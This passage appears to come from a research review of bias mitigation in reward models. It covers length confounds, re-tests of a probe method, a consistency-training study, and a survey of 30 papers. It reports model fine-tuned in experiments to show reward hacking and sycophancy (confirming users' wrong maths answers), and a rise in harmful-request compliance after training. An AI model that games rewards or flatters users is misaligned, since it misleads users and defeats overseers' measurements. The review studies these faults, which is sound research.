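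Pooling responses to different prompts can mislead because their scores also differ for reasons other than length. Suppose a reward model scores a 100-word answer to an easy question at 4 and a 200-word answer at 5. For a hard question, it scores a 500-word answer at 0 and a 600-word answer at 1. The longer answer to each question leads by 1 point. But a line fitted to all four scores slopes down by 0.88 points per 100 words, because the hard question has longer answers and lower scores. Subtracting that line removes the pooled correlation but increases the longer answer's lead to 1.88 points. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both depend on comparisons within a prompt, so they would favour length more than before.

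In the re-test, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers, fell below its starting level in two cases and rose in two others. In one case, accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 3.6 points. Two of the declines were larger than statistical noise would explain. They could be overcorrection or substitution, but the team did not measure the other features needed to tell which. The probe method still improved quality for four of the five reward models. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so the failure on the remaining model comes from a re-test of their own method.

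### Agreement as a training target

Lamparth and colleagues list a few earlier results as cases of substitution that nobody had named. One comes from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, in which Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to agree with itself across different samples or wordings of a prompt. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, each to show one kind of misbehaviour, then applied seven of these methods.

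Across all seven methods, reward hacking fell in 63 per cent of runs, while sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem, fell in only 25 per cent. One of the methods makes a model's internal activations the same with and without a misleading cue in the prompt. On average, it cut reward hacking by 55.2 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 18.8.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes behaviour that varies between samples and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. When they compared training answers from a small and a large model, the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Similarly, agreement in an ensemble filters out private errors and leaves shared ones. The explanation is incomplete, however. In most tests, the answers the methods scored higher were no more or less misaligned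 than the rest, and on an instruction-tuned Llama model the average change in sycophancy was close to zero.

These results are weaker evidence of substitution than they may seem, because the models that hacked rewards were not the ones that flattered users, so none exchanged one fault for the other. Another measurement is stronger evidence because it covers a second fault in the same models. On StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who measured only reward hacking would have missed this increase. But it may be a general effect of further fine-tuning rather than a result of suppressing the original fault.

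### What published mitigations report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on bias mitigation in preference learning to see whether any reported enough to establish success. None did.

| Evidence about true reward | Works |
|---|---|
| It fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| It rose in the trained or selected responses, but the work did not report changes in a stated set of other features | 12 |
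| The work did not measure its change in the policy's responses | 13 |

For two of the five works that show a decline, the evidence comes from the team's own re-test. The five also include Singhal and colleagues' length-balancing experiments, whose results fit overcorrection, but substitution is also possible because nobody measured the other features.

The survey shows that evidence is missing, but it does not show that the mitigations failed. All 12 works that reported a gain may have succeeded without any drift. Each gain could also have come with an increase in another bias, and the quality measure could have missed a loss elsewhere. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the policy's responses, although a length correction is likely to change it.
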